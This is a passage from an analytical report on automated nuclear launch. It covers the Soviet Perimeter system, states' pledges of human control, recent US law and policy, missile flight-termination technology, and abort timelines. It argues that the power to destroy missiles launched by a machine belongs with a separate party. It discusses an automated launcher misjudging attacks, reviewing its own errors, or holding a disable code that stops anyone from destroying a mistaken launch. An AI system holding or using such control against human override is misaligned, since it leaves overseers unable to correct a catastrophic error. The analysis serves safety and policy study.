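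One of the study's scenarios contains a compromise between these arrangements. At minute five the president learns that missiles are heading for Washington, orders a launch if the city is destroyed, chooses the response and stays on the line. The line then goes dead, and at minute twelve detectors confirm nuclear explosions on Washington and many other targets. A human has made a decision about this attack, and the crew only has to establish that the president's condition has been met. A false report of explosions is also less likely than a false warning of incoming missiles, because natural events are very unlikely to look like nuclear explosions. This is no longer launch on warning, since warheads have already exploded, but it could still get the missiles out of their silos in time.

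The analysts did not recommend any of these procedures. They wrote that if the United States found them unacceptable, it could abandon launch on warning as a way of protecting its missiles, or decide that the missiles did not need to survive an attack of this kind.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand" in the West, to ensure retaliation if a US strike killed the Soviet leadership. Much of the public evidence about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on it, and from Bruce Blair, who described it in the *New York Times* in October 1993. David Hoffman gives a detailed account in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

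According to these accounts, the Soviet leadership or General Staff would activate the system in a crisis, giving advance permission to retaliate. A small crew of duty officers waited in a deeply buried bunker. If they had lost contact with the leadership and a network of sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they were to launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. As the rockets flew over the country, they would broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. In a test in November 1984, a command rocket transmitted the order to an ICBM, which then launched. The system went on duty early in 1985.

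A system can use command rockets without being automatic. The US Air Force kept similar rockets until 1991, and its crews would have launched them only on orders. In Perimeter, the automated parts were the sensors and the relaying of the order to the missiles. Soviet designers had considered a version with no crew, but Hoffman reports that the leadership rejected it.

It is less clear how much the officers in the bunker could decide. If their instructions were to launch once the conditions were met, their job was little more than working through a checklist. They would have had no leader to consult and little information from outside. But unlike a circuit, they could have hesitated or refused.

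Perimeter was also a system for riding out an attack. It waited for nuclear explosions, so it could not have been set off by sunlight on clouds, which caused the false alarm of 1983, or by a faulty chip, which caused the one in 1980. Yarynich argued that it made the Soviet Union safer because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait when a warning was doubtful. Still, a single nuclear explosion with some cause other than an attack, combined with a breakdown in communications during a crisis, might have looked to the crew like the attack they were there to answer.

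Russian officials have confirmed that Perimeter outlived the Soviet Union. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in December 2011 that it was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that it was working and had been improved. Neither gave a technical description, so outsiders don't know what sensors and rockets it uses now, or whether its crew still has the same role. No public evidence supports rumours that Perimeter is always switched on, that it can launch with nobody in the bunker, or that AI now runs it.

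### What governments have promised

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since endorsed human control in some form. The Arms Control Association has collected their statements, some of which cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the information behind it.

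| Who and when | What they committed to or supported | Does it reach warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Apparently, through the word "informing" |
| Britain, June 2022 | "Human political control" at all times, whatever the use of AI | Not explicitly |
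| United States and China, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| China, November 2025 | Humans take ultimate responsibility, and weapons stay under human control | Not explicitly |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons remain under human control | No |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop, in all cases, for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Apparently, through the word "informing" |
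| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" | Unclear |
| Pakistan, in comments to the United Nations | Support for meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use | No |

Pakistan also joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the outcome document of a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI. The document repeats the wording from August 2022.

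None of these statements is a treaty, and none includes a way to check compliance. The key terms are also undefined. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found limited clarity about what states mean by "human in the loop" or "meaningful human control". Russia objects to putting "meaningful human control" and several similar phrases into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them.

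The disagreement matters most for warning. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, the phrase has historically meant that people check the information from the command system, deal with technical problems and make the launch decision. On that reading, a government that replaced its warning teams with an AI system would break its promise even if the president still gave the order. On a narrower reading, the president's approval would be enough, even the two-minute signature. The US, British and French wording fits the broader reading better, since it mentions actions critical to "informing" a decision. But the three governments have not agreed with other nuclear powers on which actions are critical, or on how much a human must do to be involved.

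In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that invited governments to submit their views, and the Russian and Pakistani comments were replies to it. In late 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which called for human control over such systems. A large majority voted in favour, but the United States and Russia voted against. These resolutions do not bind states.

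An article in War on the Rocks argues that promises of human oversight are too weak because errors can spread through a complex system even with a human in the loop. It proposes that states set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. Such a limit would at least cover the whole system, including warning. But, as with false alarms, no government could confirm from experience that its system met the limit.

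### US law and the memorandum of June 2026

The United States has also put a version of the principle into law. According to Section 1638 of its defence act for fiscal year 2025, AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition. It also concerns steps taken after the president has decided, such as crews turning their keys, so an AI system could write the recommendation that the president approves without violating it.

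Congress is considering a stricter rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made in a separate bill, to ban using AI to target nuclear weapons. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate bill also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning military attacks, but does not say what that judgement would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If the ban became law, it would rule out an AI system that launched on its own, and probably one that launched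 unless a human vetoed it, but would still allow a system that recommended a launch.

The direction of executive policy is less certain. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it requires AI systems to be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and to respect the chain of command, defined as a succession of individuals. These rules bind government agencies, though a president can change them at any time. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may deal with nuclear forces.

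The memorandum also cancelled its Biden-era predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, and the guidance issued under it. This included an October 2024 framework that forbade agencies to use AI to remove the human from the loop in presidential decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration had repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop a month earlier, so the policy appears to stand. However, a written prohibition that supported it is no longer in force, unless the annex or later guidance restored it.

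The other document affected is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which the memorandum ordered the department to update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The existing version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for autonomous functions in weapons. It too requires appropriate levels of human judgement, a standard that Liang says has lacked a clear definition. When it came out, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. Because the directive is about weapons, it is poorly suited to warning networks and software that advises a president.

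### Whether any state lets AI order a launch

There is no public evidence that any state lets an AI system order a nuclear launch today. Perimeter is the closest documented case, and the evidence suggests it kept human officers between the sensors and the order.

North Korea's position is the most ambiguous. Its September 2022 law on nuclear forces provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. This resembles the prearranged responses on the 1981 list. The law probably means that officers would carry out standing orders if an attack killed Kim Jong Un, since there is no public evidence of a machine that would issue the order. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it has no declared policy on how it would order their use.

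Secrecy limits how much anyone can conclude from this. A state that automates its retaliation to deter an attack has a reason to announce it, because a threat can only deter an enemy who knows about it. But the Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter, which had been on duty for more than eight years when Blair described it in the *New York Times*.

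## How a nuclear missile could be destroyed after launch

Flight termination means deliberately destroying or disabling a missile after launch. Test ranges do this when a missile malfunctions in flight, so much of the technology already exists. But a missile launched by mistake would be working normally, and its engines would probably have burned out before anyone discovered the error. The explosive charge that test ranges use would then no longer help.

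### Flight termination in tests

During a test, a range safety officer tracks the missile's path and monitors the data it transmits about its condition. If the missile strays and endangers people, the officer destroys it by radio command. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), a set of rules shared by US test sites, gives the range's safety staff control of the flight termination system. The organisation flying the missile may not trigger the system without their approval.

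The radio command sets off an explosive charge on the motor casing. A solid-fuel motor is a tube of propellant burning under high pressure, so splitting the tube ends the thrust. NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* describes the sequence for the space shuttle's boosters. The officer would send an "arm" command several times, pause for a second, then repeat a "fire" command until the charge went off. The charge, shaped to concentrate its force along a line, would cut the casing open along 70 percent of its length.

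The aim is to stop the missile where it is, with as little further damage as possible. Under the range standard, the charge must break up the propellant without detonating it and must barely change where the wreckage falls. The process must be irreversible once it starts and must work even if the missile's other systems have failed. The required reliability is at least 99.9 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

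These systems have destroyed real ICBMs in test flights. On 1 November 2023 the Space Force destroyed an unarmed Minuteman III over the Pacific at 12:06 a.m., according to Space Launch Delta 30's *Minuteman III Test Provides Vital Data Before Termination*. Noozhawk's *Vandenberg Officials Mum on Outcome of Minuteman ICBM Test* reported that the missile had left its silo in California at around midnight, so it had flown for only a few minutes. The Air Force blamed an "anomaly" but did not say at the time what had gone wrong. Flight control officers had ended another Minuteman III test in the same way in July 2018, according to Molenda's *Minuteman III Flight Test Terminated After Anomaly Detected*. Russian test missiles have also carried self-destruct systems. Flight International reported that in October 1998 a Topol-M ICBM destroyed itself after its first stage burned out. Russia's missile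 forces denied that the missile had failed and said they had been testing the self-destruct system.

Some newer rockets can end their own flights. A SpaceX Falcon 9 made the first launch with an autonomous termination system in February 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*. An onboard computer compares the rocket's position with limits fixed before launch and fires the charge if the rocket crosses them. The Space Force likes these systems because they need less equipment on the ground. A commander quoted in the magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* estimated that a launch uses about 16 range systems when termination is human-operated and about five when it is automated.

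An autonomous system of this kind could stop a nuclear missile that veered off course, but not one launched by mistake, because that missile would be following its planned path. Nothing on board could show that the warning had been false, so that information would have to reach the missile by radio.

### Armed missiles have no such device

The US military does not fit these systems to its nuclear-armed missiles. Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, noted this in the fullest public study of the subject, *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990). John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Peter Levin, a technology executive, found that this had not changed when they revisited the idea in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024). They wrote that nobody can recall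 or deactivate a nuclear missile after launch.

The gap seems inconsistent with an agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971. It requires each country to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage" if an accident or unauthorised act could lead to the detonation of one of its nuclear weapons. Frankel looked for any official study of how to do this to a missile in flight, but found none through searches of Air Force and contractors' archives or conversations with former officials, including Robert McNamara and Harold Brown.

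At least one Soviet missile in service carried a self-destruct device. The 8K14, a short-range missile known in the West as the Scud-B, had an automatic system for destroying the warhead's charge in the air, according to Missilery.info's *APR system for 8k14 missiles*. It acted if the missile turned more than ten degrees from its set direction or if the engine shut down at the wrong time. The described system took no radio commands, and the crew could switch it off. Like the Falcon 9's computer, it responded only to faults in flight, so it could not be used to stop a missile launched on a mistaken order.

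### Frankel's destructive action link

Frankel called his proposed device a destructive action link (DAL), by analogy with the permissive action link that locks a weapon before launch. He designed it mainly for accidental and unauthorised launches, but he also considered how it would affect launch on warning. The DAL would work in five steps.

1. **Detect the launch.** A country would need immediate notice of its own launches. Sensors beside the silos, a radar at the missile field or circuits in the launch control centre could provide it. The infrared satellites that watch for enemy missiles can also see friendly ones, including those fired from submarines.
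2. **Inform a control centre.** The news would go to a local DAL centre or to one higher in the chain of command.
3. **Decide.** Frankel left this to whoever held the authority to launch, which works for a rogue launch but is awkward when that person has made the mistake.
4. **Send the code.** The centre would transmit it through satellites, because the missile would soon be beyond the horizon.
5. **Let the target country confirm the result.** The centre would tell it the missile's position, path and time of destruction, over a link like the Moscow–Washington hotline, so that it could watch.

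The code would be a random number, and the missile would store a copy. A circuit would compare the two digit by digit and act only if every digit matched. Frankel used numbers of 32 binary digits, or bits, which gives about four billion possibilities. He limited how many attempts the missile would accept so that an enemy could not try them all.

Frankel then calculated how powerful the satellite's transmitter would have to be. He took the demanding case of a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, 42,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth. He assumed that it would send 50 different 32-bit codes six times each within ten minutes, transmitting for only a tenth of that time. The satellite would therefore have to send 50 × 32 × 6 = 9,600 bits in 60 seconds, or 160 bits per second, which is extremely slow by modern standards.

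A slow signal helps because the receiver can listen to a very narrow band of frequencies and so picks up little noise. The required power is

*P* = 100 × *kTB* × 4π*R*² / (*Gσ*)

Here *kTB* is the noise in the receiver, the product of Boltzmann's constant, a temperature of 300 kelvin and a bandwidth of 160 hertz. Frankel wanted the signal to be ten times stronger than the noise and allowed another factor of ten for losses, which gives the 100. The term 4π*R*² accounts for the signal spreading out over the distance *R*. *G* is 158, the factor by which a 40-centimetre dish on the satellite concentrates the signal towards the Earth. The last term, *σ*, is the effective area of the missile's antenna, which is only about eight square centimetres because the antenna has to receive from every direction. The required power is about 12 watts, roughly that of an LED light bulb.

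Launch on warning could involve the whole force of about 400 US ICBMs, so fifty codes would not be enough. The power needed rises in proportion to the number of codes, so 400 separate codes would need a little under 100 watts, or twice that if they were sent in five minutes instead of ten. A satellite could supply either amount without serious difficulty. Frankel expected most of the cost to come from launching the satellites and from fitting an antenna and receiver to each re-entry vehicle, the shell that carries a warhead down through the atmosphere.

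The calculation leaves out deliberate jamming, but in a mistaken launch the target country would badly want the signal to get through. Frankel also noted that communications are likely to be intact after an accidental launch, since there has been no all-out attack. The same is true after a false alarm.

### What to destroy, and when

The easiest method would be to disarm the warhead by remote command and let it fall. Frankel thought this was the cheapest option but would not rely on it alone, because the target country would still see a warhead approaching and could not tell that it was harmless. If that country also launched on warning, it might fire back.

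Destroying the missile during the boost phase would avoid much of this problem. Test flights already use the necessary apparatus, and the missile would not yet have appeared on the target country's radars. But the people in charge might need longer than the boost phase to learn of the launch, judge whether it was legitimate and send the command. Frankel therefore wanted to be able to destroy the warheads in midcourse, high above the Earth.

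A charge on the booster is useless once the engines have burned out, because the warheads are then coasting towards their targets and no longer need the booster. Each re-entry vehicle would need its own receiver and means of destruction. Existing range practice offers little help, because the US standard's section on terminating the flight of re-entry vehicles expressly excludes warheads.

The other side also has to be convinced that the warhead has been destroyed. Frankel considered putting a conventional explosive on the re-entry vehicle, large enough for the other side's radar to detect the blast, but saw that a dishonest government could stage an explosion that left the warhead intact. A very small nuclear explosion in space would give better proof, because satellites could detect its X-rays. It would also be the method most likely to alarm people, because it would mean setting off nuclear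 weapons during a nuclear scare, perhaps hundreds if the whole ICBM force had been launched.

Cruise missiles fly under power for hours, so they are easier to stop. A missile's computer could disarm the warhead, turn the missile towards empty ocean and make it climb to where radar could detect it, or it could crash the missile.

Allen and Levin updated the idea with modern satellite communications and considered what an abort command could do at each stage of the flight. They proposed a one-way link through which the president could stop a missile but the missile could not transmit anything. The table combines their stages with Frankel's concerns about proof. The times are for an ICBM that takes 30 minutes to reach its target.

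| Stage | Minutes after launch | What a command could do | What the target country could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 0–5 | Destroy the booster or send it off course | Satellites may detect the launch and the end of the plume |
| Midcourse | 5–29 | Destroy or disarm the warheads | Radars could follow an explosion, but not a silent disarming |
| Re-entry | Most of the last minute | Nothing, because radio signals cannot get through | Warheads arriving |
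| Final descent | Last few seconds | Disarm the warhead | Too late to matter |

The gap at re-entry occurs because the warhead moves so fast that it turns the air around it into plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas that blocks radio waves. According to Allen and Levin, re-entry and descent together last about a minute, and the plasma clears only a few seconds before detonation. They consider an abort in those seconds technically possible, probably from a transmitter in space. This would be a poor time to plan an abort, because a missed signal would leave no time to try again, and a target country with a launch-on-warning policy would have decided whether to launch long before.

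Allen and Levin also suggest sending the missile into outer space. They acknowledge that this could only work while an engine was still running, because after burnout gravity determines the missile's path.

They say that even a signal as slow as a navigation satellite's, about 50 bits per second, would be fast enough. That is true for one missile, since a 32-bit code would take less than a second to send, but sending 400 separate codes just once would take more than four minutes. The much faster satellite links they also describe would solve this problem. Allen and Levin want the Pentagon to build the capability into Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman III. Designing it in from the start would presumably be easier than modifying missiles already in silos.

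### Command destruct and default destruct

Frankel's link is a form of command destruct, in which the missile flies on unless it receives a coded order to destroy itself. With default destruct, the missile destroys itself unless someone has supplied proper authorisation.

Russia's warning network had decayed after the Soviet collapse, and Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the US government on nuclear weapons for decades, was looking for ways to assure Russia that no US attack was under way. In *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces*, Garwin (1997) outlined a scheme in which a submarine's missile would destroy itself after launch unless the national command had sent an authorisation code. The same hardware would automatically report the authorisation to Russia. The code could apply to one specific missile and expire after a few minutes.

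This arrangement needs no radio link to the missile in flight, because the code goes to the submarine before launch. It would be a strong safeguard against a rogue crew, whose missiles would blow up. But it would not stop a mistaken launch, because a president who believed a false warning would send the code with the order, and after that nobody could bring the missile down.

To protect against false alarms, the missile would have to destroy itself unless it received a second authorisation code by, say, the middle of its flight. That would give leaders time to learn more, but it would also require the radio link that Garwin's scheme avoids.

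Test ranges already use a design of this kind. The range standard allows a "fail-safe" system that destroys the missile if it loses the command signal for longer than a set period. Designers can connect two receivers so that both must lose the signal before the charge fires. Even so, a radio fault can destroy a working missile, and the organisation running the test has to accept that risk. In a war, such a fault could leave a country unable to retaliate.

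The designs differ most when communications fail.

| Design | Communications fail in a mistaken launch | Communications fail in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Command destruct | The missile hits its target | The missile hits its target |
| Default destruct, authorised before launch | If the authorisation has arrived, the missile hits its target; if not, it destroys itself | The same |
| Default destruct, confirmed after launch | The missile destroys itself | The missile destroys itself and the retaliation fails |

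In a hypothetical example, the link to the missiles works 99 percent of the time in a false alarm but only half the time in a real attack, because explosions have damaged the ground stations. With command destruct, one in a hundred missiles that leaders try to stop would keep flying, and no genuine retaliation would be lost. If the missiles needed a confirming code after launch, all those launched by mistake would destroy themselves, but so would half of those fired in retaliation. A military that keeps missiles ready to guarantee retaliation would be very unlikely to accept that loss.

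Command destruct therefore suits launch on warning better, because its link has to work only when there has been no attack. The weak point is common-cause failure, in which the fault behind a false alarm also cuts the link. Frankel mentioned that the satellites relaying the destruct code could also carry the infrared detectors that watch for launches. Sharing satellites would save money, but one fault could then both cause a false alarm and block the destruct code. Separate satellites, computers and ground stations would be safer.

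### The abort clock

Frankel estimated that a destruct system would give leaders about 20 extra minutes, the flight time of their own ICBMs, to find out whether an attack was real. How much of that time they could use depends on when the evidence arrives.

Take a false alarm of a Russian ICBM attack, which the president answers by launching US ICBMs.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | False alarm |
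| 20 | US ICBMs launch |
| 25 | Boost ends; a charge on the booster can no longer stop the warheads |
| 30 | Enemy warheads are due, but nothing explodes |
| 35 | US warheads near the top of their arc; reports confirm that there have been no explosions |
| 49 | Re-entry begins and blocks the radio signal |
| 50 | US warheads explode |

If both the satellites and the radars wrongly show an attack, the first clear proof of the error may be that nothing explodes at minute 30. Checking with the places that should have been hit could take up to five minutes, so leaders would know by minute 35 at the latest. A destruct charge on the booster would be five to ten minutes too late, because boost ended at about minute 25. A device on the re-entry vehicles could still work, and leaders would have 14 to 19 minutes to use it. If sending all the codes took ten minutes, as Frankel assumed, they would have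 to start by minute 39.

The launch time in this example is simplified. On Blair's timeline the ICBMs launch between minutes 22 and 27, so the last of them might still be boosting at minute 30. Nearly all the others would have finished boosting by then, and all of them would have finished by minute 35. A booster charge would be more useful against an accidental launch, because a control centre that had given no launch order could recognise the error at once.

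Submarine missiles and faster launches change the available time a good deal. The next table assumes that, on both sides, ICBMs fly for 30 minutes and submarine missiles for 15, with five minutes of boost and one minute of re-entry. These figures are rounded, and missiles fired from a submarine close to its target could arrive sooner.

| False alarm | Response | Boost ends | Silence exposes the error | Re-entry begins | Time left to abort |
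|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM attack, due at minute 30 | ICBMs launched at minute 20 | 25 | 30–35 | 49 | 14–19 minutes |
| ICBM attack, due at minute 30 | Submarine missiles launched at minute 20 | 25 | 30–35 | 34 | 4 minutes at most |
| Submarine attack, due at minute 15 | ICBMs launched at minute 10 | 15 | 15–20 | 39 | 19–24 minutes |
| Submarine attack, due at minute 15 | Submarine missiles launched at minute 10 | 15 | 15–20 | 24 | 4–9 minutes |
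| ICBM attack, due at minute 30 | ICBMs launched automatically at minute 5 | 10 | 30–35 | 34 | 4 minutes at most |

A destruct system could not reliably stop submarine-launched missiles because they leave so little time. A country also has the least reason to launch these missiles on warning.

The last row matters for automated launch orders. When both sides' missiles take half an hour to arrive, launching a minute earlier leaves a minute less to abort after the absence of explosions shows that the warning was false. If a machine launched at minute 5, its missiles would land at minute 35, very soon after that point. Evidence that came earlier could still help. In the two false alarms that Blair described, the warning crews needed eight minutes to cancel the alert. If missiles had left at minute 5, even a booster charge could have stopped them, with two minutes to spare. But an error not discovered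 until minute 30 would leave almost no time to destroy the missiles.

The target country must also decide whether to launch, and its deadline comes before the missiles re-enter the atmosphere. Russian satellites would detect the US launch at about minute 20. If Russia also allowed itself 20 minutes to decide, its deadline would be minute 40. American leaders who realised their mistake between minutes 30 and 35 would then have only five to ten minutes to destroy the warheads, tell Moscow what they were doing and give Russian radar operators time to see it. If the missiles had come from submarines, the Russian deadline would fall at about minute 25, before anyone in Washington knew that the alarm was false.

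## Why the destruct command would have to be held by a separate party

A destruct link is useful only if its holder can recognise a mistake and is free to act on it. A president who has ordered a launch can learn that no warheads have exploded and then send the destruct code. When a machine has ordered the launch, the argument for giving the code to someone else has five steps.

1. An automated launcher will sometimes order a launch that nobody should want.
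2. Under launch on warning, there is no time to review the order before the missiles leave.
3. Any review must therefore come after launch.
4. If the system that made the error reviews its own order, it will repeat the error.
5. The power to destroy the missiles must therefore rest with someone else, who has separate information.

Steps 2 and 4 claim too much as they stand, and the argument leaves open who the "someone else" should be.

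### How well the steps hold up

An automated launcher would have to interpret a steady stream of ambiguous data. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM* (Borja, 2020) reports that US infrared satellites record about 8,000 events a year, of which about 200 are missile launches. Ground crews have less than five minutes to decide whether to report each one to higher command. Few of these events look anything like an attack, but the launcher would have to judge about 22 of them a day, for decades, without a serious error.

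A machine can also do exactly what its designers specified and still be wrong. Borja gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in December 1999. Its software mistook turbulence in the Martian atmosphere for contact with the ground and shut off the engines slowing its descent. The software met its specification, which had not allowed for the turbulence.

Some launches would be wrong even though the attack was real. The Office of Technology Assessment gave two possible responses to the 1981 scenario in which fifty Soviet missiles attack half of the US ICBM force. The president could decide not to launch, because the other half of the force was safe, or could fire fifty warheads at Soviet silos and tell US embassies, including the one in Moscow, what the strike was for. A machine with one fixed response might fire everything. Whoever reviewed its order would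 need the authority to judge the response as well as the warning.

None of this shows how often an automated launcher would go wrong. One that waited for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, might go wrong very rarely. But no one could show that it never would, so step 1 still holds.

Step 2 is true only of some attacks. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the time available for a decision ranges from twenty minutes to none. In twenty minutes, people can review a machine's recommendation before launch, even if hurriedly. If a machine launches at minute 5 when the missiles would be safe in their silos until minute 20, its designers have caused the shortage of time and can fix it simply by making the machine wait. Stopping a missile in its silo is much easier than destroying one in space. Step 2 therefore applies when the machine has already waited until the last safe moment,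 or when an attack from submarines leaves no time. It also assumes that the state insists on launching before the first explosion.

Where step 2 holds, step 3 follows. The one real advantage of a late review is that it can use the best evidence of a false alarm, the absence of explosions. Waiting for that evidence would leave 14 to 19 minutes to destroy ICBMs launched at minute 20. But a late review would be much less dependable in a real attack. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that if communications were damaged, the sensor data from the first few minutes could be the most complete information leaders would have for a long time. If a reviewer could not reach anyone, the cause might be a real attack or just a broken link.

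Step 4 is plausible. A machine that checks the same data against the same rules will usually reach the same answer, just as NORAD's faulty system reported a second false attack when engineers reran it in June 1980. The machine could reach a different answer if new data arrived and its rules covered them. For instance, it could cancel its own order if detectors had reported no nuclear explosions by minute 35. Self-review can therefore correct some errors caused by missing evidence, but it offers little protection against a fault in the rules, the model or the way the machine reads its data, because the same fault would affect the second check.

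Step 5 therefore has to cover faults in both the sensors and the machine's reasoning, because nobody can know in advance which will occur. A new judge looking at the same faulty sensor data would probably make the same mistake, so a dependable review needs new information. It also needs a new judge, because new information might not help a machine whose reasoning was wrong.

### Precedents for a separate holder

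Test ranges have long kept the destruct command away from the people who want the missile to fly. This arrangement covered live nuclear weapons in 1958, when the US Army fired two Redstone missiles from Johnston Island in the Pacific and exploded their warheads at high altitude. *Operation of Missile Carrier for Very-High-Altitude Nuclear Detonations* (Elliott, Kennedy and Grau, 1959) reports that the missile flight safety officer served on the task force commander's staff, outside the launch project. He could not see the missile from his bunker, so he followed it on a tracking display and on television. He could shut off the engine or destroy the fuel tanks by radio. On the second shot, he could also prevent the warhead from arming if the missile flew almost straight up instead of turning.

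The launch team had meanwhile relaxed one of the missile's own checks. A Redstone in military service would arm its warhead only if it stayed close to its planned path. At the request of a military weapons organisation, the project widened the permitted deviation so that the warhead could still explode if the missile strayed further. Elliott and colleagues thought this was safe because the danger area was so large, and they may have been right. But people who want a launch to succeed have a motive to loosen the checks that might stop it, which is a good reason to give somebody else control of one check. In this test the separation was incomplete, because the officer relied on the launch project for tracking data.

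Range safety officers at the same island destroyed malfunctioning nuclear-armed Thor missiles three times in 1962, once while the missile was still on the launch pad. There was no nuclear explosion, but the accident on the pad badly contaminated it.

Launch and destruct powers can also belong to different organisations. In January 1963 an agreement between NASA and the Pentagon confirmed that the Air Force could require destruct systems on NASA's rockets, according to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site. The Air Force's authority lasted from liftoff until the rocket reached orbit.

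Range safety is a good precedent for separating authority, but a weaker guide to judging a launch. A range officer has to decide whether a missile is off course, which tracking data can show in seconds. Someone reviewing a launch on warning has to decide whether another country has attacked, and tracking the launched missile does not help with that.

The US ICBM force already has a veto that one set of crews holds over another. Aircraft can launch the missiles by radio if the ground control centres are out of action, but while those centres are working, they continuously block such commands. On 23 October 2010 a badly seated circuit card cut five centres in Wyoming off from all fifty of their missiles for just under an hour. According to Borja, the missiles could still have obeyed a launch command from the air, and the ground crews could not have blocked it. The veto depended on the link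 that the fault had cut. The Air Force had traced similar trouble to another loose card in 1998 but never carried out some of the recommended repairs.

### Frankel's rule on authority

The idea of vetoing someone else's launch while the missiles are in flight goes back at least to 1981. The Office of Technology Assessment mentioned a suggestion that, if launch authority had passed to the crews of airborne command posts, surviving leaders could disarm missiles in flight to "veto or change" a decision "made by others". The study did not explain how this would work, but the suggestion divides power as step 5 requires, except that military crews order the launch instead of a machine.

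Frankel seems at first to disagree, because he argued that only those with the authority to order a launch can define which launches are unauthorised. He concluded that, at the level of the president and the other national command authorities, the two decisions "must lie in the same hands". This makes sense for a launch that a president has ordered, because a separate official who could destroy the missiles would have the final word on whether the country used nuclear weapons.

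At any level of command without the authority to decide on a launch, he instead wanted different people to carry out the launch and destruct functions, so a missile crew would not control the destruct code for its own missiles. If launch authority passed lawfully to a lower level, he wanted destruct authority to pass to that level too.

An automated launcher is better described as carrying out a decision that others have made than as having the authority to decide. People wrote its instructions and switched it on, and it has no authority to determine which launches its government would disown. Under these rules, it is therefore in the position of a crew, so it may launch missiles, but someone else should hold the power to destroy them.

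If the machine held both the launch and destruct commands, nobody could stop a launch caused by a fault in its reasoning. A government might argue that by letting the machine launch alone, it has passed launch authority to the machine. Read literally, Frankel's rule about delegation would then give the machine the destruct command as well. But Frankel was writing about delegation to people, who can take responsibility and change their minds. Most nuclear-armed states have also endorsed human control in some form, so they would find it hard to claim that a machine had inherited the president's authority.

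Frankel also proposed a disable code, which would permanently switch off a missile's destruct mechanism to stop an enemy from using a stolen destruct code. Leaders could send it once they had irreversibly decided to launch, except in a launch on warning. He suggested keeping this code high in the chain of command even when launch codes went lower, so that a control centre could still destroy a missile fired through a misunderstanding. An automated launcher should not have the disable code either, because it could then prevent anyone from destroying a missile it had launched by mistake.

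### Who could hold the command

Governments have considered automated launch mainly for an attack that kills their leaders, so any plan for the destruct command has to cover the case where those leaders are dead. Command destruct usually gives the right result, because the leaders are probably alive to send the command in a false alarm, and if they are dead, the attack is probably real.

This reasoning fails if the launcher treats a loss of contact with the leaders as enough evidence of an attack. A communications fault could then both trigger the launch and block the veto. Such a launcher should also require confirmed nuclear explosions, and the destruct command should travel over separate links.

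The best default also depends on why the state has automated its launches. If it wants to guarantee retaliation after its leaders are dead, the missiles must fly on unless someone stops them. If it only wants to get the missiles out of their silos faster than people can decide, it is easier to defend destroying them by default unless a leader confirms the machine's order. The leader would then make the real decision while the missiles were in flight, but an enemy could prevent the retaliation by killing the leaders.

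The table assumes that the state wants retaliation even if its leaders are dead.

| Holder | Who can act if the leaders are dead | What the default should then be |
|---|---|---|
| President | A lawful successor, if one is in contact | Missiles fly on |
| Separate military command | Its surviving officers, under standing instructions | Missiles fly on unless the officers establish that there was no attack |
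| Several holders of split codes | The survivors, if there are enough of them | Missiles fly on if too few survive |
| Another state | The foreign government | Missiles fly on, but an attacker would send the code |
| Second AI | The AI | Missiles fly on unless separate sensors show that there was no attack |

The president is the obvious holder of the code under Frankel's rule. This choice creates no rival authority, the president would be reviewing the machine's order rather than his or her own, and there is a legal line of succession. The weakness is that, unless someone arranged a separate briefing, the president would get information from the same warning centres whose data had set off the launcher.

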